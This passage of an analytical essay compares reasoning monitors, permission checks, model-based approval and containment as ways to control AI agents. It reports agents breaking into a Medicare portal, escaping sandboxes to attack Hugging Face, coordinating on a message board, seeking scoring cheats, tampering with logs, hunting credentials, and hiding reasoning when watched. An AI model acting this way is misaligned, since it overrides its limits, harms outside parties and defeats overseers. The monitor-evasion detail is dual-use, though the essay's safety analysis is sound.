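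This weakens the argument that an agent has to write down a difficult plan. It is hard to say by how much, because the 40 minutes refer to a student's work on a maths problem. Planning to deceive an employer over several days involves different skills, and nobody has established how the two compare. A long task also requires many tool calls, which appear in the record whether or not the agent writes anything.

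The jump from 6 minutes to 40 changes very little for the office agent. Its shortcut was always easy enough to take without writing anything down, so the employer's monitor already depended on the agent's habit of describing what it is doing.

That habit may also be growing less dependable. In March 2026, OpenAI began reporting how well its models can follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". A low score is reassuring because it suggests the model can't shape the text at will. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time in long reasoning texts. Rates for more than 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, but most were below 10%.

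By December, the UK institute had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests show what models can do when instructed, and the institute gives no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. In a simulated test, recent models also got past a monitor more often than earlier models did when the monitor read only their actions.

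All such tests are harder to interpret because a model that recognises a test may write different reasoning there than it would in real use. In one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Exame reports that OpenAI checked six models for the same suspicion and found it in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions it analysed from real use of Codex.

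OpenAI also found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they are told they are being monitored. This could be a problem in an office, because the employer has to tell its staff about the monitoring, and an agent with access to their mail may read the notice.

The developers' reports agree with the institute's. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI had already reported a substantial decline for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI reports that when its agents tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning remained transparent. METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in altering its reasoning.

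The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or that takes long reasoning to carry out. This seems right, and it suggests that reading the reasoning is more worthwhile for an agent that spends hours on a company's source code than for one that books appointments. The coding agent's record is also likely to contain less information about people's health.

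### Keeping training pressure off the reasoning

Developers have the most control over whether a model writes candidly, and they try to preserve that candor by grading its answers and actions but not its reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which accompanied the paper by Baker and colleagues, reports that ungraded reasoning can be so frank that models planning to subvert a task would write "Let's hack". In the paper's experiment, penalizing such thoughts taught a model to hide them.

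Ungraded reasoning may contain things a company doesn't want to show its users. OpenAI suggested having a separate model summarise or clean up the text for display, while leaving the original unchanged.

Training can also change a model's reasoning even if the developer doesn't grade that reasoning. If training penalises long answers to save computing power, the model learns to reason less, and the monitor has less to read. A model may also learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in a low reward. OpenAI named both risks in 2025.

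The rule is also easy to break by accident. A bug might send the reasoning to a grading program that should see only the final answer, and training would then favour whatever reasoning the grader scored highly. The finished model's reasoning might look normal, so the developer would have to find the mistake in its training code and logs. Outsiders would depend on the developer to look for such mistakes and report them.

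The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. In 2025, OpenAI followed two of its large training runs and found no material decline in monitorability, though it warned that much larger runs might differ. The study that The Decoder described in March 2026 found that reinforcement learning made models far worse at controlling their reasoning, which helps monitoring. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling their reasoning, as can training on text generated by other models. The studies used different models and measures, so their results may not conflict, but a developer can't assume that a result for one model will hold for the next.

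OpenAI's November study also found that models can do more without written steps if they are better at predicting text in their initial training, or if developers change their architecture in certain ways. Leaving the reasoning ungraded does not prevent this. Developers pursue these changes because they make models more capable, so avoiding them would mean giving up some capability.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded also has a drawback. Puduppully and colleagues point out that rewarding only correct answers favours reasoning that helps a model reach them, whether or not each step is valid. Developers could grade the steps as well, and some researchers have tried this to improve reasoning in maths. But an agent that learns to write steps a grader approves of may also learn to write excuses that a monitor approves of. A developer that wants to use the reasoning as evidence of misconduct should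 probably accept some invalid steps, since it can check the agent's work in other ways.

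## Permissions decided outside the agent

A file server can block the office agent from opening the benefits spreadsheet whether or not the agent's reasoning is honest, complete or readable. Computer security specialists have worked on such checks for more than 50 years, and their early papers give a useful standard for judging what a monitor lacks.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, which stands between programs and the resources they use, such as files and devices, and compares each request with a list of permitted accesses. The monitor must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

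Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles that security engineers still use. One of them, complete mediation, restates Anderson's demand that the system check every access. Another, least privilege, gives each program and user only the access their job requires. This second principle is needed because even a flawless check is useless if its rules allow everything. The office agent needed one insurance number, so least privilege would rule out giving it a file with everybody's.

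| Requirement | Permission check on a file server | Language model that reads the agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every access | Yes, for the files on that server | No. It usually reads about actions that have already happened, and sometimes only a sample of them |
| Resists tampering | Yes, if the agent can't change the permissions | Partly. The agent writes much of the text that the monitor judges |
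| Small enough to verify | The rule and the code that applies it can be short | No. Tests can estimate its miss rate but can't prove that it will catch a particular action |

Real file servers also fall short of this standard, because they run on operating systems with millions of lines of code, some of which contain flaws. But an administrator can read the rule for the benefits folder and predict what the server will do, while nobody can predict a language model's behavior this way.

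### One request, step by step

Suppose the worker's employer gives its agents permissions of their own. The attempt to open the spreadsheet would then go as follows.

1. The employer gives the agent its own account instead of letting it log in as the worker. Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of permissions a "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability. If the agent used her login, the file server's log would show that she had opened the spreadsheet herself.
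2. The worker delegates the errand. She lets the agent read her mail and calendar and use the clinic's booking page. She can pass on only access that she has, and here she passes on a small part of it.
3. The employer's authorisation server issues a credential, a short piece of digitally signed data. It names the worker, the agent, the permitted resources and the purpose ("book an appointment"), and it expires after 15 minutes. The agent can't alter it without invalidating the signature.
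4. The agent asks the file server to open the spreadsheet and presents the credential. The server checks the signature and the expiry time, then looks for the benefits folder among the permitted resources.
5. The folder isn't there, so the server refuses. The agent can ask the worker to type in her insurance number or to extend its permission.
6. The server logs the time, the agent, the person it was acting for, the file and the refusal.

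Most of the technology for setting permissions outside the agent already exists. OAuth, the standard that lets one app use part of a person's account on another app without their password, supports limited credentials that expire. An extension lets a credential identify both a person and the program acting for them. The harder problem is deciding what the credential should cover when the task is open-ended.

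The credential's short life and narrow scope matter because agents sometimes look for other ways to get access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another agent uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, a code-sharing site, to an internal computing cluster. A token that gave access to only one calendar for 15 minutes would have done little harm in either case.

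Delegation is harder to follow when one agent hands part of its work to another, because the second agent receives the first one's instruction where a user's message would normally be. Whatever the first agent asks for then looks authorised, so Anthropic has a classifier check each handoff. Credentials could set a firmer limit if each handoff could only narrow the permissions they grant. An agent allowed to use only the clinic's booking page could not open the worker's mail, even if the agent above it told it to.

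### What the check needs to know

To make this decision, the server needs only the requested action, which agent is asking, for whom, under which errand and until when. The log entry for the refusal would leave out the suspected diagnosis and the guess about the meeting with HR, but an investigator could see from it immediately that the agent had tried to open a folder outside its errand.

It would still be personal data. So would the log of permitted requests, which would include the visit to the neurology clinic's booking page. A credential with the purpose "book neurology follow-up" would reveal the clinic's specialty even if the agent never reached that page. The employer could keep purposes general and log sensitive websites under a code that only an investigator can look up. Over several months, though, even a sparse log would show when she worked and which organisations she dealt with.

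More precise rules also need more information. To let the agent send the insurance number only to the clinic that issued the referral, the permission system must be able to identify that clinic. An employer that keeps refining its rules may give the permission system much of the information it hoped to keep from a monitor.

### What rules miss

A permitted action can serve a purpose that nobody approved. The worker let the agent read her calendar to find a free morning, and it used the same calendar to guess why she was meeting HR. An access rule can't allow the first use and forbid the second, because both require reading the same calendar. If she also let the agent write to colleagues, it could tell her manager about the scan without breaking any access rule.

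Nobody can foresee every errand, either. If the clinic had moved its bookings to a new website, the server would refuse a legitimate request, and the errand would stop until the worker approved the new address. After enough interruptions, people tend to grant far more access than a task needs.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command that began with "python", although a Python script can do almost anything on a computer. One settings file gave standing approval to a command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions switched off.

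Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed altogether. In such a session, the software correctly enforces rules that stop almost nothing.

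### People who approve everything

Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that a person has a chance to judge whether the access is needed. A prompt that asks a user to approve an agent's command is a modern example, though it is useful only as long as the user reads it.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts, and in August 2026 it gave the figure as 97%. These rates don't show whether users are paying attention, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful person might also approve 97% of them. Testing their attention would require giving them a command they should refuse.

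Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers use an agent on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had seen 50 or more prompts.

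Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It let through only six that a tester had refused, so having these testers review commands as well would hardly have helped.

Anthropic ran this study while preparing to replace the prompts with the classifier, and the testers had little reason to be careful because the code wasn't theirs. Developers protecting their own work would probably refuse more than 13.6%. Indifference to somebody else's code is less likely to explain the decline over a session, because it should affect early and late prompts alike.

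Users pay attention to some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge. An office agent could similarly ask the worker once, at the start, for access to her mail, her calendar and the clinic's website, and ask again only if it needs something else. A prompt about the benefits folder would then be unusual enough for her to notice.

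### When a model gives the approval

OpenAI and Anthropic have also delegated much of the approval to models. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, became the default for Claude Code on several subscription plans in August. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans, which would extend this kind of approval beyond programming.

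OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the sandbox sets the technical limits, such as where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, while the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent answers those requests instead of the user. In a sample of internal use that Trębacz and colleagues describe, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have prompted the user without Auto-review. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. The working agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

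The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, an even higher share than people do, but the approval rate is again a poor measure of judgement. Tests with invented dangerous actions measure it better. The reviewer denied 90.3% of those in which an agent was overeager, going beyond what its user wanted. It also denied 99.3% of a set of data thefts and similar attacks caused by prompt injection, where somebody hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

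Anthropic tested its two-stage classifier on real actions. A fast filter first checks each action, erring towards blocking it, and the model then reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of the overeager actions taken from real sessions. With only 52 overeager actions in the test, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

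In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. Anthropic has not found a rewording of the classifier's instructions that fixes this without making the classifier worse overall. Credentials avoid the need for this judgement, because whoever issues them decides in advance whether the agent can overwrite the history.

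A model has an advantage over fixed rules when nobody has written a suitable rule. Somebody at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. An administrator could have written a rule forbidding that role, but only if they had anticipated the need for it.

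### How independent the approving model is

The model that approves actions is separate from the agent that proposes them. Trębacz and colleagues point out that training an agent to finish its task gives it an incentive to treat a refusal as another obstacle. The approving model's only task is to decide whether an action should run, and it decides before the action runs, unlike a monitor that reads the record afterwards.

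Neither company's reviewer reads the agent's private reasoning. Anthropic also removes the agent's other text and the results its tools return, so the classifier sees only the user's messages and the tool calls. The company wanted to prevent the agent's text from leading the classifier to a bad decision. When it put the removed text back, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, which is consistent with the British test in which reading the reasoning made a monitor miss more.

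A version given only the tool calls missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it didn't have their requests. These experiments suggest that a good decision requires both the proposed action and the user's request, and that adding the agent's account of itself may make the decision worse.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the company's reviewer typically receives relevant tool outputs and the messages that the agent shows its user, so it could receive the clinic's letter. Anthropic's classifier would receive the office worker's request, the search for "referral" and whatever the agent entered in the booking form, including her insurance number, but not the letter. Codex also keeps transcripts of its reviews by default, which creates another record.

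In other respects the approving model is less independent. It comes from the same company as the agent and often from the same family of models. GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed Codex's requests when Auto-review came out, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the classifier in Anthropic's first description of auto mode. The agent and the approving model may share blind spots, as the UK institute warned about monitors.

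This kind of review also doesn't check every access. Auto-review looks only at requests to go outside the sandbox, and Claude Code lets its agent read files without consulting the classifier, because reading changes nothing. That is sensible on a programmer's own machine, where the user has usually chosen the files. An office agent built the same way could open the benefits spreadsheet without any review.

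No one can verify the model completely either. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this class of system to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that it doesn't defend against an agent that hides its intentions, because the agent could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

A test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much such a reviewer adds. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and just under 6% with Auto-review, so the reviewer cut successful attacks by about 70%. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so the result is due far more to the models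 than to the classifier. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures from Australia's universal health insurance scheme.

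Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the break-in. The agent submitted commands through the page where the public requests reports, which it could do without an account or password, and the server ran them. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the Australian government hadn't found any either.

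| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
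| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI had therefore known for 29 days before it told anyone in the government. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* notes that OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox for tips about security flaws instead of contacting somebody senior.

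The agent got into the government's portal through the public interface without a password, so requiring one for the private files would not have been enough. The portal should have accepted only requests for statistics. When it failed to do so, least privilege could have limited the damage. The server evidently carried out the agent's instructions with permission to read program files and write to its own disk. If the reporting software had been able to read only the published tables, the same flaw would have given the agent very little.

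The health institute's permission check refused the agent and protected the institute's data, but it did not stop the agent from looking for a less secure server.

OpenAI could also have blocked the access before any request reached Australia. Cutting the agent off from the internet would have prevented it, but the task was research that used public websites. Site-by-site permissions would probably not have helped, since a Medicare statistics site is an obvious place to look up medical spending. A model like Auto-review could reasonably have approved a first visit to the site.

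The check would have had to cover each request to the site, not just the first visit. OpenAI could have routed the agent's traffic through a gateway that the agent didn't control, with a rule allowing the agent to fetch pages and published data but not to send instructions for a server to run. The gateway might miss a disguised instruction. A reviewing model could check requests that the rule doesn't clearly settle, and it wouldn't need the agent's reasoning to flag the creation of a file on a government server as unrelated to looking up statistics.

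OpenAI could also use refusals by other organisations. Auto-review interrupts Codex after three denials in a row, but it counts only its own denials. An agent that has just failed to get non-public data from one agency deserves closer scrutiny when it approaches another, and a gateway could apply stricter rules for the rest of the task.

Since the breach, OpenAI has mainly described faster detection. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet activity. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that he said this monitoring let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but the monitoring did not prevent the agent from getting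 in.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised that investigators would also look into why the government's own systems hadn't noticed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November but didn't release the findings. Outsiders therefore can't tell which of the portal's protections failed, or whether other government sites have the same weakness.

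The Australian government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require AI companies to report such incidents, and to create a regulator that can impose penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A reporting duty would shorten delays like the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the breach and said nothing. It would do less to shorten the 54 days before that, when neither OpenAI nor the government had noticed the breach.

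## Limits on what an agent can reach

As the Medicare breach showed, a permission check protects only the system behind it. Containment restricts the agent itself, so it can work even if the systems the agent might attack have no protection.

### The parts of containment

| Part | What it prevents | How it commonly fails | Does it read content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An isolated machine | The agent's programs reading or changing other computers | A flaw in the isolation software, or a service that many machines share | No |
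| Limits on outgoing traffic | Contact with systems that aren't on an approved list | An approved service passes requests on to other places | Usually only addresses |
| Separate credentials | An agent using the access of its user or of another agent | Shared logins, or working passwords where the agent can find them | No |
| Limits on what it may start | New programs, accounts, servers or agents that outlast the task | The agent gains administrator rights and lifts the limit | No, only the type of request |
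| A means of stopping it | Further actions once somebody sees a problem | Nobody uses it, or something the agent started keeps running | No |

The isolated machine is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container shares the core of the operating system with the computer that runs it, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer, which gives a program fewer ways to escape but uses more computing power. Escape is still possible.

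A filter on outgoing traffic compares each address with a list. The office agent's list could include the worker's mail server, her calendar and the clinic's booking page. The filter would work without information about why she was seeing a doctor, but its log, like a permission log, would identify the clinic.

Email is harder to contain because an approved mail server can deliver messages to anyone. A filter that read the messages would reintroduce the loss of privacy that containment otherwise avoids. Software that only measures how much data leaves could detect a copied database but would miss a single sentence about someone's multiple sclerosis.

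Stopping an agent may not stop the work it has delegated to other agents. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* gives a hypothetical military example in which an operator suspends a system's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but another agent that the system had given part of the work keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders a team of agents to stop and then checks that none of them can still use its systems. An organisation can run this drill without reading the agents' reasoning.

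### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 all five parts failed at OpenAI. The company's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of whether a model can find and exploit software security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

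Each agent worked in its own container, without direct internet access. Because agents often need to install software, OpenAI let them use a package service inside its network that fetched software from outside. Many of the agents shared one login for it. The boundary therefore depended on this service only fetching packages.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. The ExploitGym paper says that some tasks may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they communicated by leaving notes in the package service.

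Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Unlike the reviewers of OpenAI's monitoring that summer, they could tell readers that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

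According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's account gives more emphasis to the agents' search for ready-made solutions, which they expected to find at Hugging Face.

Containment gets much harder as the number of agents grows. If each of 1,200 independent agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a gap, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents share a message board, the one that finds the gap can tell the others. Containment therefore requires keeping agents apart from one another as well as off the internet.

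On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine hosting its container and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead. The next day another agent found 14 Hugging Face logins that people had exposed online and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

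OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of the package service under the agents' activity | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it without the shared login and resumed the tests on 7 July |
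| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

About a day after the tests resumed, agents got back onto the internet. On 19 July, in the hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents broke out onto another of OpenAI's machines and read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, told the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found that the agents held credentials Hugging Face already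 knew an attacker had taken.

Ordinary monitoring of networks, accounts and services produced the alerts in June and July. OpenAI's replay suggests that chain-of-thought monitors would probably have helped, but it shows only when they would have raised an alert, not how people would have responded. In June, the people who responded to an alert let the test continue.

AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods would have prevented the attack but may not hold as agents improve. The first claim seems right. OpenAI repaired the package service in early July but left it connected, then removed it entirely after the breach. Removing it two weeks earlier would have closed the route the agents used. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers share the worry about more capable agents.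 Something nearly always remains connected, and agents that can find unknown flaws will test it.

### Boundaries that were never there

The incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July were a different kind of failure. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* explains that OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary, while Anthropic's reached real systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic's agents then used fairly conventional techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

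TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in an offline simulation. A real company's website would then have looked like part of the exercise. One model published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems, including a security vendor's, installed it.

A missing boundary is in some ways worse than a weak one, because an agent can cross it without breaking anything that would set off an alarm. The earliest of these incidents went unnoticed for about three months. But this kind of failure is also much easier to prevent. Before each run, a small program inside the test environment could try to load a public web page and cancel the run if the page appeared. OpenAI is adding automatic probes of this general kind, and they don't read anything an agent writes.

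Reading the agents' reasoning might not have helped in these tests, because reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it did in the British test of GPT-6 Astra. Diario TI reports that METR found something similar in an incident with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't.

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute had an incident after deliberately leaving agents connected to the internet. According to OpenAI, the institute wanted agents to be able to download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The instructions listed the networks agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but no technical controls enforced these limits. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including Mythos 5's attempt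 to get malicious code into a software project.

The institute noticed on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began. Scientific American reports that general monitoring had picked up unusual network traffic. Eurasia Review adds that the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That is a good response time, but the malicious code stayed out of the project because the maintainer rejected it.

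### Training and testing offline

Both companies have since restricted access for more of their agents. Anthropic had already removed live internet access from some internal evaluations, and on 9 October it announced that it had done so for all of them. The change doesn't cover ordinary use inside the company, where some of the unintended actions it reported that day happened.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it was cutting off internet access for the training of its frontier models. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) connects the decision to the series of incidents, which by then included September's escape through a misconfigured DNS. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that the agents still have browsers, coding tools and programs to operate. However, they browse an "offline world" of stored web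 pages and can communicate only with approved agents. OpenAI says most testing doesn't need the live internet either. Under the plan it published in August, some lower-risk research can still fetch live pages case by case.

Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI used its models with the strongest hacking skills to attack the new environment. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the company gave the models source code and configuration files, and that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents escaped from virtual machines and found ways to signal to each other through shared hardware. They also found flaws in nearly all the connections that OpenAI had to leave open for measurements, logs and login checks, and these flaws gave them limited internet access.

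Some of those connections exist to let people see what the agents are doing. OpenAI considers complete physical separation unworkable for now because it needs outside services to run and observe its experiments. Monitoring therefore weakens containment somewhat, since each channel that carries records out is another target an agent could attack.

OpenAI says its attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is only partly reassuring, because the company tested its own defences and the claim does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would catch. The claim also means that OpenAI's containment now relies partly on its monitors.

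OpenAI writes that the stricter standards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the July attack, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined each kind of work separately before restoring it. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, cited by the Greek technology site InfoCom, said in September that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many different tools and resources.

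InfoCom also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that disconnecting whole data centres would in effect require research teams to move into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone. OpenAI avoided most of this problem by disconnecting the agents but not the researchers. That is a sensible compromise, though it keeps the connections in which the attacking agents found flaws.

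The loss of realism is harder to measure. A stored booking page can teach an agent where to click, but it doesn't include live replies from a clinic, such as a message that Thursday has just filled up. Developers can simulate such replies, but only the ones they think of. In a security test, an agent without live tools may do worse than it would if a real attacker were using it, and its developer might then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. That risk was a fair reason for the UK institute to leave internet access on, but it should have enforced the list of forbidden systems with controls outside the agents.

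### Agents that have to reach real systems

An agent in training can practise on a copy of a clinic's website because nobody needs the appointment. If a page is missing, the run fails and the developer loses a little computing time. The office agent is booking an appointment that someone needs, so it has to reach the clinic's real site.

Containment does little to stop an agent from misusing access it was legitimately given. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, points out that an agent with authorised access is already past a network's defences. It could gradually collect data, credentials and influence without breaking a rule at any step. Anyone who takes over the agent gains access to every account whose credentials it holds.

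Most containment measures still work for a deployed agent. The employer could run each errand on a fresh virtual machine, connect it to the mail server, the calendar and the clinic but not to the shared drive, and delete the machine afterwards. The agent couldn't have opened the benefits spreadsheet, though it could still have misused the worker's mail. Many other tasks need even less access. An agent that tidies a spreadsheet or repairs code can often work with no connection until somebody collects the result.

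Deployed agents also have protections that OpenAI had removed for ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI gave its models the software and instructions from the released version of Codex, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also ran Auto-review on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These are the company's own early results, but they suggest that the July attack is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents misbehave.

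Official guidance has concentrated on training and testing. On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that the term covers significant actions by highly capable agents that break the limits on their task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. The practices recommend monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. In TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent works. The executive also recommends relying on logs that the receiving system writes, since the agent can't edit them.

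### Containment without detection

Verma (2026) warns about relying on containment in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published in December by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. She argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock their agents down after the summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. She believes people can't contain or control what they can't see.

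Anthropic's incidents support her argument, because the company believed for months that its tests were offline and had no warning that they weren't. OpenAI's attacks on its own environment also support it. The company found signalling channels in the hardware that a list of blocked internet addresses would never have covered.

Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's connection, and they would have done so even if nobody had been watching. But the agent could keep looking for another way out. Reporting each blocked attempt gives people a chance to stop an agent after the first few, instead of leaving it free to try indefinitely. Detection matters most when the barrier is imperfect and the agent is persistent, as in most of the incidents of 2026.

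Control also requires more than seeing a problem. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and the tests were running again when the agents attacked Hugging Face. It lacked a rule that crossing the boundary ends the run, and somebody with the authority and tools to enforce it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, and software that can halt every test of a given type at once.

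Verma's argument also doesn't establish that anybody has to read an agent's reasoning. The UK institute noticed unusual traffic, and Hugging Face caught the intruders from its own side without access to what they had written. Any outside connection by an agent in a sealed test environment is suspicious, so a monitor only needs to detect the connection. But the office agent sends mail and fills in forms all day, and a message that reveals the worker's diagnosis looks the same on the network as one that doesn't. A person or program would have to read the message to detect the disclosure, though not necessarily the reasoning behind it.

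## Whether monitoring can replace authorisation and containment

If a person or program has to read the office agent's messages anyway, the worker's employer might ask why it also needs permissions and barriers. The employer could instead give the agent all of the worker's access, watch everything the agent does, and step in when something looks wrong.

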